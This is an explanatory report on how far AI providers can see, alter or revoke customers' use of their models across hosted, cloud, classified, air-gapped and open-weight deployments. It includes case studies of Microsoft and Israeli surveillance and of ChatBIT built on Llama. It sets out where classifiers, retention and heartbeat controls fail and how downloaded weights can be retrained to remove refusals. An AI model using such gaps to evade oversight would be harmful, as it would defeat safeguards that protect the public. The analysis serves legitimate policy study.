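# Who can enforce an AI provider's usage policy when the customer runs the model privately

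## Usage policies and the places a model can run

A usage policy sets out what people may and may not do with an AI company's models. All the large American developers publish one. These policies prohibit uses such as building weapons, defrauding people, producing sexual material about children and running mass surveillance. Customers agree to the policy when they sign up and can lose access if they break it.

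An AI provider can cut off a customer who breaks its usage policy only if it can detect the breach and shut off access. It can do both when a person uses a public chatbot. But banks, ministries and armies often want to run a model somewhere more private: in a cloud they already use, behind a government security boundary, or in a room with no outside connection. The policy's wording can stay the same in all of these places, even as the provider's ability to enforce it shrinks to almost nothing.

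A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights in usable form and enough computing hardware can run the model. The provider is the company that supplies the model and writes the usage policy, such as Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for the GPT models or Google for Gemini. The customer is the organisation that uses the model. The host operates the machines on which the model runs, and can be the provider, a cloud company, a contractor or the customer. In a hosted deployment, the customer sends requests over a network to machines that the provider or its cloud partner runs. In a private deployment, the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or that the provider cannot access.

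### Rules, rights, safeguards and powers

Arguments about usage policies tend to confuse policies, contracts, safeguards and powers. A policy only states which uses are forbidden. A contract gives someone a right, such as the right to end the service if the customer breaks the policy. A safeguard makes forbidden uses harder. It may be software around the model, such as a classifier that sorts requests into acceptable and suspect ones, or a tendency to refuse that the provider trained into the model. A power is what someone can actually do, which depends on who controls the machines, who has the passwords and who has people in the building.

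The right to enforce a usage policy, the ability to enforce it, and knowledge of violations are often separate. A company can have the right to terminate a licence but no way to make the customer stop using the model. A cloud operator may be able to shut a customer off at any moment but have promised by contract not to. If a model on an isolated network refuses a request, the safeguard has worked, but the provider may never learn that anyone made the request.

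In February 2026, OpenAI announced terms for classified work with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed that other laboratories had reduced their safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas it would keep running its own classifiers in the cloud. This is one competitor describing others, so it deserves some caution, but there is a real difference between a usage policy alone and one backed by a safeguard that the provider has the power to keep running.

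Enforcement draws on three powers. The first is seeing what a customer uses the model for (visibility). The second is changing how the model behaves, by replacing the weights, adjusting the filters or shipping an update. The third is stopping the use altogether (revocation). A party that has one of these powers may lack another. For example, one provider discussed below can stop a model but cannot see how it is used. To find out who holds each power, it helps to ask who has the weights, who stores the requests, who installs updates and who can cut the connection.

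### The provider's own service

The simplest arrangement is the provider's own API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to the provider's machines and receives answers. The provider keeps the weights, receives every request, decides when to update the model and can disable the customer's access key. Even if it agrees to zero data retention, meaning that it does not store requests and answers after processing them, they still pass through its machines.

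Enforcement depends less on who owns the data centre than on who operates the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to a Claude service that Anthropic runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, customers log in and pay through Amazon and the model runs on Amazon's infrastructure (for workspaces older than 18 September 2026 it may also run elsewhere), but Anthropic operates the whole stack and processes the requests and answers. AWS likewise tells customers that Anthropic processes their data outside the AWS boundary. Customers accept Anthropic's Usage Policy when they set up an account, and Anthropic can enforce it as it does on its own API. Amazon can also cut off access, because a customer who loses the Amazon account can no longer log in to Claude.

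### Other companies' clouds

AWS also offers Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS rather than Anthropic runs the model. In every region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one "model deployment account" for each provider. After the provider delivers its model, AWS copies the software for running it into that account, and the provider cannot access the account from then on. AWS's *Data protection* states that providers therefore have no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and the model's answers.

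A provider such as Anthropic cannot see whether customers who run its model on Amazon Bedrock are breaking its usage policy, and Amazon takes over part of the enforcement. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms and of the providers' use policies, ask a customer for an explanation, and suspend a customer who does not comply or reply. AWS reserves the right to check but does not promise Anthropic, or anyone else, that it will check thoroughly.

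The provider can still set conditions on supplying the model, as Anthropic has done. AWS's *Data retention* lists three recent models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, that customers can ordinarily use only if they let Amazon keep their requests and the models' answers for up to thirty days and possibly have staff review them. If a customer's settings forbid this, Bedrock returns an error. Amazon's staff do the reviewing, and the content never goes to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, has no such condition, and Amazon stores nothing when customers use it, whatever their settings. A provider can therefore decide for each model how closely the host must be able to monitor its use, even though the provider can't monitor that use itself.

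Google's platform, long known as Vertex AI and now as the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, similarly offers Claude, xAI's Grok and several Mistral models alongside Google's own. Google promises not to share prompts or responses with third parties, including the companies that made the models. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that Google's terms govern the handling of data. Google also sets the dates on which old versions of Claude retire from its platform, which can differ from Anthropic's own, so Google decides when customers there must stop using an old version. Customers can turn on logging of their own requests, which doesn't give Google or Anthropic access to the content. Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least thirty days of these logs so that they can investigate possible misuse themselves.

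Microsoft's Foundry platform offers both models operated by their developer and models operated by Microsoft. Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry, whether it runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud or on Anthropic's own machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* specifies that in the Azure version, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models itself and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft employees review flagged material against Microsoft's code of conduct and product terms, and Microsoft can throttle or suspend the account. Whether anyone enforces OpenAI's own policy on these customers therefore depends on how far Microsoft's rules overlap with it.

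For many other models in the same catalogue, Microsoft provides the machines and processes the data, while each model's licence governs what the customer may do with it. The same product therefore divides responsibility in three different ways. Knowing that a ministry "uses Claude on Amazon" or "uses GPT on Azure" is not enough to tell who could catch the ministry misusing the model. On Amazon, it could be Anthropic or Amazon, depending on which of two similarly named services the ministry bought.

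### Government regions and classified systems

Cloud companies run separate regions for government work, with stricter rules on who may enter and administer the machines. In the United States, the relevant labels are FedRAMP High, the most demanding standard for unclassified civilian systems, and the Pentagon's numbered Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, DefenseScoop).

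Anthropic directs customers who need FedRAMP High or Impact Levels 4 and 5 to Bedrock, because Amazon alone operates it. Anthropic therefore cannot see these customers' prompts, which limits its ability to enforce its usage policy. This limit may be unintended, since it follows from wanting fewer companies to have access to the data. The limit applies to agencies whose misuse of a model could do more harm than most.

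The Pentagon also has its own portal, GenAI.mil, which it announced in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, all at Impact Level 5. The portal has limits that do not come from any provider's usage policy. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official as saying that users have no API access and cannot build agents, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks by itself. It also reports that suppliers and deployment methods differ by security level, so what is true of the portal may not be true of secret networks.

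A classified enclave is a government computing environment for secret material, closed to people and connections that the government has not approved. Models often get there inside a contractor's product. In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that Claude would run within Palantir's platform, on Amazon's cloud, at Impact Level 6, which covers material classified up to secret. In such an arrangement, a cloud company and a contractor stand between the provider and the military users. The provider's rule reaches those users only if each contract passes it on to the next party, which lawyers call flow-down. Reports of a breach have to come back the same way, through people with security clearances who may not be allowed to discuss it. Anthropic has told a court under oath that it can do little in such systems. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, provide for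 its own cleared employees to work alongside the government.

The customer can also stop using a model, but if other systems depend on it, that mostly means replacing it, which can take months. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates the announcement to 27 February 2026 and the formal notice to 3 March. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months before. The department still had not finished after half a year, even though it had full authority over its own networks and strongly wanted to drop Anthropic.

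### Machines on the customer's premises

Google goes furthest of the leading American providers in letting customers run a closed model, one whose weights the provider does not publish, on their own sites. When Google announced the plan in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model available this way, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not then support this for their latest models. The product, Google Distributed Cloud, comes in two versions that differ sharply in what Google can do after delivery.

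For the connected version, the customer buys the exact type of server Google has certified, a Dell machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a Google technician installs the software on site. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google continues to manage that software, while the customer keeps all of its data on the premises. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the server's owner should not be able to read what it holds, including Google's model weights.

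The server must also keep proving to Google which software it is running, through a cryptographic process called remote attestation. Google calls this signal a heartbeat, and if it fails for more than thirty consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google presents the mechanism as a protection for the integrity of the system, but it could also use it to revoke access by declining to answer the signal. The heartbeat carries no record of the questions people put to the model. Google can therefore stop the installation but cannot see how it is used, so any decision to stop it would have to rest on information from elsewhere. The private setup also limits the customer's choice of model, since the only one Google lists for this product is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025.

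The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud has no outside network connection. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available on this version on 27 August 2025, with audit logs and access controls for the customer. Google says the version never needs to contact the company and takes its instructions from a control system on the site. Under Google's instructions for installing new software, somebody downloads it elsewhere, carries it in on an external drive or thumb drive, and checks a digital fingerprint to make sure the file is intact. No heartbeat signal can pass between the site and Google, so any mechanism for stopping the model would have to be in the software before it is brought in, or arrive with an update that the customer chooses to install.

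An air gap blocks outside networks, but it does not necessarily keep out the provider's employees. The customer can run the installation or hand it to a trusted partner. Google also operates some sites itself, where it monitors continuously and keeps audit logs. For a smaller, portable version, Google or its delegate installs the equipment and then hands it to the customer. Two ministries could therefore own identical air-gapped racks with Google staff operating only one of them, so questions about logs have to go to whoever operates each installation.

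The last case is downloadable weights, which some companies publish as files that anyone can copy. Once a customer has a copy on its own hardware, it needs nothing more from the publisher. If the customer uses a hosted copy instead, the host can still intervene. For example, OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss models are also available on Bedrock, where AWS exempts them from the retention of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's other models but can still suspend the account. A customer removes every outside party only by running open weights on its own machine.

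The table compares these forms. The row for classified enclaves is the least certain, because the terms vary by contract and few of them are public.

| Form of deployment | Who holds the weights | Who stores requests and answers | Who installs updates | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API, including Claude Platform on AWS | Provider | Provider, unless it has agreed to keep nothing | Provider | Provider |
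| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, in accounts closed to Anthropic | AWS for some models; for others only the customer, if it keeps logs | AWS, on its own schedule | AWS |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Google | Google's terms decide; Anthropic receives nothing | Google | Google |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Azure or on its own machines | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft through the Azure account |
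| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft, for flagged material | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Government region (Claude on Bedrock) | AWS | AWS or the agency | AWS | AWS or the agency |
| Classified enclave through a contractor | Cloud company or contractor, inside the enclave | Government and its contractors | The host, with government approval | Government, contractor or cloud company |
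| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Customer's server, inside encrypted virtual machines | Customer | Google | Google or the customer |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Customer's site | Whoever runs the site | Whoever runs the site, from a portable drive | Whoever runs the site |
| Downloaded weights on own machines | Everyone who has a copy | Customer | Customer | Customer |

### One forbidden request in each place

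The providers' bans on surveillance are aimed at bulk profiling. For example, an agency could have a model score several million residents for political loyalty, using records of their addresses, journeys, purchases and posts. OpenAI counts mass domestic surveillance among its red lines, and it was one of the two uses at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

On its own API, the provider has a fair chance of noticing the breach. Classifiers may flag the requests, and staff can review what the company has stored. A single request is hard to recognize as a breach because it concerns one person and may look like ordinary office work. The breach shows up mainly in the volume and sameness of the questions, which the provider can see. If the provider has agreed to zero data retention, it can still check requests as they arrive, but it has no archive to search if a suspicion arises later.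 If it decides to stop the agency, it can disable the agency's API key.

If the same agency uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, enforcement depends on Amazon. With Claude Fable 5.2, Amazon keeps up to thirty days of the agency's traffic and may have people read it. With Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon keeps no traffic and can detect a violation only through whatever automated checks it runs as requests arrive. Amazon can suspend the agency in both cases. Anthropic would learn of a violation if Amazon, a journalist or an employee of the agency reported it, and could then press Amazon to act. On Google's cloud, Anthropic can't see the agency's traffic either, and Google can suspend the agency.

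On Microsoft Foundry, flags go to Anthropic when the agency uses Claude. When it uses an OpenAI model, they go to Microsoft unless the agency has obtained approval for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. With that approval, Microsoft does not store the prompts or have staff read them, but automated review may continue and can still lead to limits on the account.

The analysis for Bedrock also applies in a government region. GenAI.mil has an additional, accidental obstacle, which the department created and can remove. Without API access, someone would have to enter the records through a chat window, which is impractical for several million people.

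Inside a classified enclave, the people who could notice a breach of the usage policy are the contractor's engineers, the department's own lawyers and inspectors, and any cleared staff the provider has managed to place there. Some of them could also stop it. If the provider has nobody inside, it depends on others to report a breach, which secrecy law may forbid.

With the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, Google would not notice the profiling, but if it somehow found out, it could let the heartbeat lapse. At an air-gapped site, the audit logs would record the profiling for whoever administers them. If that is the agency itself, the agency would hold the evidence of its own profiling. Google could refuse to supply further updates, but the agency could go on profiling with the version it has.

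If the provider trained the model to refuse such work, that safeguard operates wherever the model runs, even offline. It will not catch every case because, as explained above, some of these requests look ordinary, and it does not send reports to anyone. A customer who has downloaded the weights in usable form can also remove it by training the model further.

### When only the licence remains

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama, the family of models whose weights Meta publishes. Some of the researchers belonged to institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team took a model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's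 acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to the policy.

Meta had a usage rule and, under the Llama licences of that period, the right to terminate the agreement with a user in breach, who then had to delete the model. But it could not alter the researchers' copy, switch it off or see the work going on. The project became known because the researchers described it in a paper in June 2024. A user who wanted to keep such a project secret would not have published.

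The military clause had some value. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Such firms have legal departments, and an exception to the policy was worth having for them. The clause had presumably been restraining users who would have obeyed a letter from Meta's lawyers anyway. It did not restrain a foreign military institute beyond the practical reach of the Californian courts named in the licence. This enforcement is limited, and it misses the least scrupulous users, who may be the main worry.

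Later licences have mostly imposed fewer restrictions. Meta kept its structure for Llama 4 in April 2025, with a licence that incorporates an acceptable use policy. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that irrevocably grants copyright permission for any purpose, and added a usage policy that amounts to a request to obey the law. The Chinese company DeepSeek had barred military use in the licence for its early models, but in January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used the MIT text for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and added one condition, that very large commercial products must display the model's name. This condition protects the brand but doesn't prevent military use.

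An older family of licences, the Responsible AI Licences, gives providers a right they may be unable to enforce. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under one of these licences in 2022. They list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the list. They also reserve the licensor's right to restrict the model's use "remotely or otherwise" if somebody breaks the terms, but the licensor has no remote means of restricting a file on a stranger's disk. Legal enforcement is also uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which an automatic process produces rather than a person. If it does not, the licence can bind only as a contract, and a person who got the file from a third party without agreeing to anything may owe the provider nothing.

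## What the provider can see

Usage policies mostly forbid using a model for certain purposes, such as fraud or mass surveillance. A provider's machines receive only text, sound and images, along with a record of which account sent them and when. The provider has to work out the customer's purpose from these or from other sources.

A provider can have four kinds of information about how a customer uses its model, some more direct than others. The most direct is the content of requests, meaning the prompts the customer sends and the answers the model returns. Metadata is information about the requests without their text, such as their number, their timing and the services the customer bought. OpenAI counts usage statistics, billing information and support requests as metadata, and a classifier's result for a prompt can remain on record after the prompt is deleted. The provider's staff also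 create business records as they sell and support the service, including contracts, internal messages and emails with the customer. Outside reports come from journalists, researchers or people inside the customer's organisation.

Metadata can show that a ministry transcribed an enormous amount of speech last month, but not whose speech it was. An email from a sales engineer may record what the ministry said it wanted the transcripts for. The content of the ministry's requests would often show whether it broke the policy, though a single request seldom does, as with the profiling of residents described above. An insider can tell a reporter what the project is for, but the provider then has to decide whether to believe the insider.

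### How monitoring works on a hosted service

Software does nearly all of the monitoring. Microsoft says that, for the OpenAI models on its Foundry platform, classifiers score prompts and answers for several categories of harm and for severity. Another program checks the customer's record over time for how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to be acting deliberately. Repeated attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards count as a sign of intent.

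When a customer's traffic looks suspicious, Microsoft may have another language model check a sample of it to see whether the suspicion is justified. This check does not store the prompts. If that model is not confident enough, Microsoft employees may read the material. According to Microsoft, they can open only content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They work from secured computers, and a manager must approve their access.

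If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can end access for customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

All of this depends on a classifier flagging something first. The classifiers look for harmful content, and much misuse contains none. If an intelligence agency records a woman telephoning her sister and asks a model to translate the call, the text is innocuous. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs for its dedicated audio transcription and translation services, the functions a wiretapping programme needs most. This monitoring is better suited to catching someone who asks for a bomb recipe than a government department that uses ordinary office functions for a forbidden purpose.

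### How long the records last

Companies that keep content for monitoring mostly keep it for thirty days. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to thirty days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic also keeps API traffic for thirty days unless the customer has a zero-retention arrangement (Anthropic, *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*). Microsoft's main documentation no longer states a number of days, but an answer on its public help forum put it at up to thirty (Microsoft Q&A, 2025).

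Amazon's practice depends on the model, and it changed twice in 2026. In April, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. It stored no prompts and let no staff read them, though it reserved the right to share anonymised classifier statistics with the companies that made the models. In June, AWS required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to agree that it could retain their content and share it with Anthropic, which could not otherwise look into the machines running the models. By the autumn, AWS had relabelled that setting as a legacy option, stopped supporting sharing with providers and taken on the human review itself.

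Anthropic still decides which Bedrock customers may use its models with zero retention.

| Service | What the company keeps for misuse monitoring | For how long | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs that may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API, older models | Prompts and answers | 30 days | Zero data retention for eligible customers |
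| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Temporary zero data retention on the Fable models for eligible customers |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Flagged prompts and answers, for human review | No published figure; up to 30 days in the 2025 forum answer | Modified abuse monitoring, with Microsoft's approval |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention until 31 December 2026 for eligible customers |
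| OpenAI models on Bedrock, except gpt-oss | Traffic that a classifier has flagged | Up to 30 days | Full zero data retention on request, for eligible customers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | None | None needed |

Thirty days of records is enough to catch a fraudster who comes back every evening, but it covers little of a government programme that runs for years. An investigator who gets a tip in the third year can read only the last month, unless the company started investigating the account earlier.

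### What zero data retention removes

OpenAI offers two exemptions from its ordinary logging, and both need its approval. Modified abuse monitoring keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs. Zero data retention does the same and also stops some parts of the API from saving conversations for the customer's later use. Under either option, uploaded files and fine-tuning data still stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

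Approved customers also become responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. This makes sense for a bank that would want to know if an employee misused the model, but much less sense if the customer itself has decided to break the policy.

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still screen requests in real time. It can block a request or report the kind of risk it found, and the provider can act against the account based on those reports. But without the stored content, nobody at the provider can check afterwards whether a flag was right. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the content.

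Connecting separate requests also becomes hard. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example first reported by Axios, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from a system administrator, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. A system that discards each conversation before it reads the next will not connect them.

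OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair but also warns any customer who is breaking the policy.

### Retention as a condition of the strongest models

Anthropic made storage compulsory for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models subject to the requirement, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November. The company reasoned that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves had stolen business customers' credentials, and that Anthropic could hardly detect this without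 watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Channel Insider quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted the move would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention."

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of them. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention for its frontier models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) compares the two companies' policies. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero retention until it was ready. Thirty-day retention remains the default for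 all six models, and the exemption is temporary and Anthropic can withdraw it, so Willing's headline overstates the change.

In both new systems, the customer can keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, and automated software examines them over time. They differ in who learns of a problem. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic announced that flags would go to the customer, whose staff would handle them. It did not mention receiving a copy, although its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic.

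This difference hardly matters when someone misuses the model with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch the thief too. But if the customer is the culprit, sending a flag only to the customer does nothing to enforce the policy. OpenAI's arrangement is better in that case, but it too can report only misuse that someone has built a detector for. Anthropic gives offensive cyber work, biological weapons work and stolen credentials as examples of what its system looks for, but does not list mass surveillance.

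### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

The fullest public example of these limits comes from ordinary cloud services. Microsoft sold software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of these products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Its reporting, which SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* also draws on, linked several accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Some Microsoft employees protested against the contracts.

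That May, Microsoft (2025) reported on a review in which its own staff and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The reviewers found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service or the AI code of conduct. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The review therefore covered only the part of the ministry's computing that Microsoft could examine.

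On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The OECD's incident record, *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), repeats the newspaper's figure of "a million calls an hour". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), which summarises the reporting, the system had run since 2022 in a separate area of Azure, and officers could replay and analyse the calls. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the military had used the calls to prepare air strikes. Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of that belonged to Unit 8200. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya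 Nadella, in 2021, but Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit meant to store.

The allegations concerned a service that Microsoft itself hosted, so the gaps it had admitted in May did not explain why it had missed the alleged use. On 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review, and noted that its standard terms prohibited the use The Guardian had described. On 25 September, fifty days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions. Smith did not name the unit or explicitly say that the ministry had broken the terms, though most reporters took him to mean that it had.

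The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. Smith said that, as a matter of principle, Microsoft does not access customers' content in such investigations. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside the company had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He described these commitments as the obstacle and did not mention any technical barrier.

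At least some of those records must have existed in May. The ministry was presumably already paying for its Dutch storage, and the first review had also examined documents. But a storage bill is hard to interpret. At the standard rate for digital telephony, 64 kilobits a second, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 400 million hours of calls. The same space could instead hold an army's drone footage or its backups. The Guardian's sources offered an explanation that the reviewers could check against the figures. Business records seem to have been enough to confirm at least part of the misuse, but not to discover it.

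Some people inside Microsoft may have known more. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026. According to The Decoder, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities. The Guardian reported that the inquiry also examined whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military. Nobody has publicly established that staff in Israel knew more, but if they did, what Smith described as a limit set by privacy was partly a failure to inform headquarters.

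The cut-off may have had little practical effect. An Israeli security official told the AP that it would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* disagreed, arguing that losing the ability to store the calls was liable to harm national security because the army used them to detect planned attacks. The official had an obvious motive to play the matter down, but later reports support his claim. The Guardian reported that after its article appeared, the data seemed to have left the country where Microsoft had stored it, and sources said that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit may have used the fifty days to move its data. Microsoft also declined to tell the AP how it would stop the military from shifting the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

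Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, writing that its "factual findings remain the same", according to Davies and Abraham (2026) in The Guardian article *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. Nobody had looked at the content in the meantime. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised to examine national security deals more carefully before signing them, train employees better on its acceptable use rules, let them report concerns anonymously, and strengthen oversight of security clearances outside the United States. Oversight of clearances matters because a government that clears a Microsoft employee may forbid that employee to tell Microsoft what they see. These measures could improve the company's business records and bring it more inside reports, but they do not let it see any more of what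 customers store.

The ministry kept its licences for Windows and Office, and according to Globes it wants to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale.

### Confidentiality against enforcement

The best argument for Microsoft's refusal to look is that hospitals, law firms, newspapers and opposition parties keep their files on the same cloud. A promise not to open those files protects them only if Microsoft keeps it even when a customer is unpopular or accused of wrongdoing. If Microsoft opened a ministry's files because of a newspaper's allegation, it would find it harder to refuse when a ministry accused a newspaper. Storing prompts also creates a risk, because hackers can steal them and courts can demand them. The law bars some customers from showing their material to outsiders. Businesses told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may read privileged legal documents or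 drug-safety reports.

A customer who doesn't want to be monitored can switch providers or download an open model, and the original provider then sees nothing. Anthropic softened its retention rule within three months of introducing it, after customers in regulated industries objected and OpenAI offered an alternative. A provider acting alone probably can't insist on much more visibility than its competitors do.

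However, a company that refuses to look at how customers use its products has to rely on luck to learn of misuse. The surveillance system had reportedly run for about three years before The Guardian exposed it, and the exposure depended on people who took personal risks to talk. According to a July 2026 shareholder proposal to Microsoft (IPJC, 2026), the company's own human rights checks missed the misuse that the newspaper found. A rule that works only when somebody leaks is difficult to enforce against intelligence services, which work hard to prevent leaks. They also have some of the strongest claims to secrecy and can do some of the greatest harm.

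The digital rights group EFF sees the Microsoft affair as a sign that a company can be held, at least partly, to its own standards. That seems right, but in this case it happened late and depended on a newspaper's reporting.

Much of this conflict disappears when the provider and the customer want to catch the same person, a case the new monitoring systems suit well, but it remains when the customer is the suspect. Reading everything to catch a few bad customers would be excessive, and it would drive away many good ones. But a good deal of enforcement doesn't require reading anything. A company can ask a ministry why it needs thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands without opening a file, and it can treat a refusal to answer as a reason to suspend the service. Microsoft and AWS already reserve the right to act when a customer ignores questions about possible abuse of their AI models. It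 is harder for a company to ask such questions before a reporter does, and to ask them of a customer worth a great deal of money.

### When secrecy law decides

In classified work, the government, not the provider, decides what outsiders may know, and the provider may count as an outsider.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

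In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He added that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported his remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

A chief executive in his position has reasons to say little, and secrecy law might have prevented him from saying more. Still, his answer fits with Anthropic's sworn statement that it can do little inside classified systems. Others ran the environment that held the prompts, answers and logs. Anthropic's business records could show that Palantir had bought access to Claude, but not what an officer typed. Outside reports did not settle whether Claude was involved. The chief executive's remark about human decisions describes how the system is supposed to work, and Anthropic could not check whether it had worked that way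 at Minab.

It also doesn't follow that anyone broke Anthropic's usage policy. The company had objected to fully autonomous weapons, and a system that suggests targets to an officer is not fully autonomous if the officer really decides. Whether he does depends on how long he looks at each suggestion and how often he rejects one. That information is in military records that Anthropic has no right to see.

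## Safeguards inside the model and around it

The refusals that a provider trains into a model are part of its weights, so they are present wherever the model runs. The separate programs around the model, together called the safety stack, work only where someone installs, runs and updates them.

### How each acts on a request

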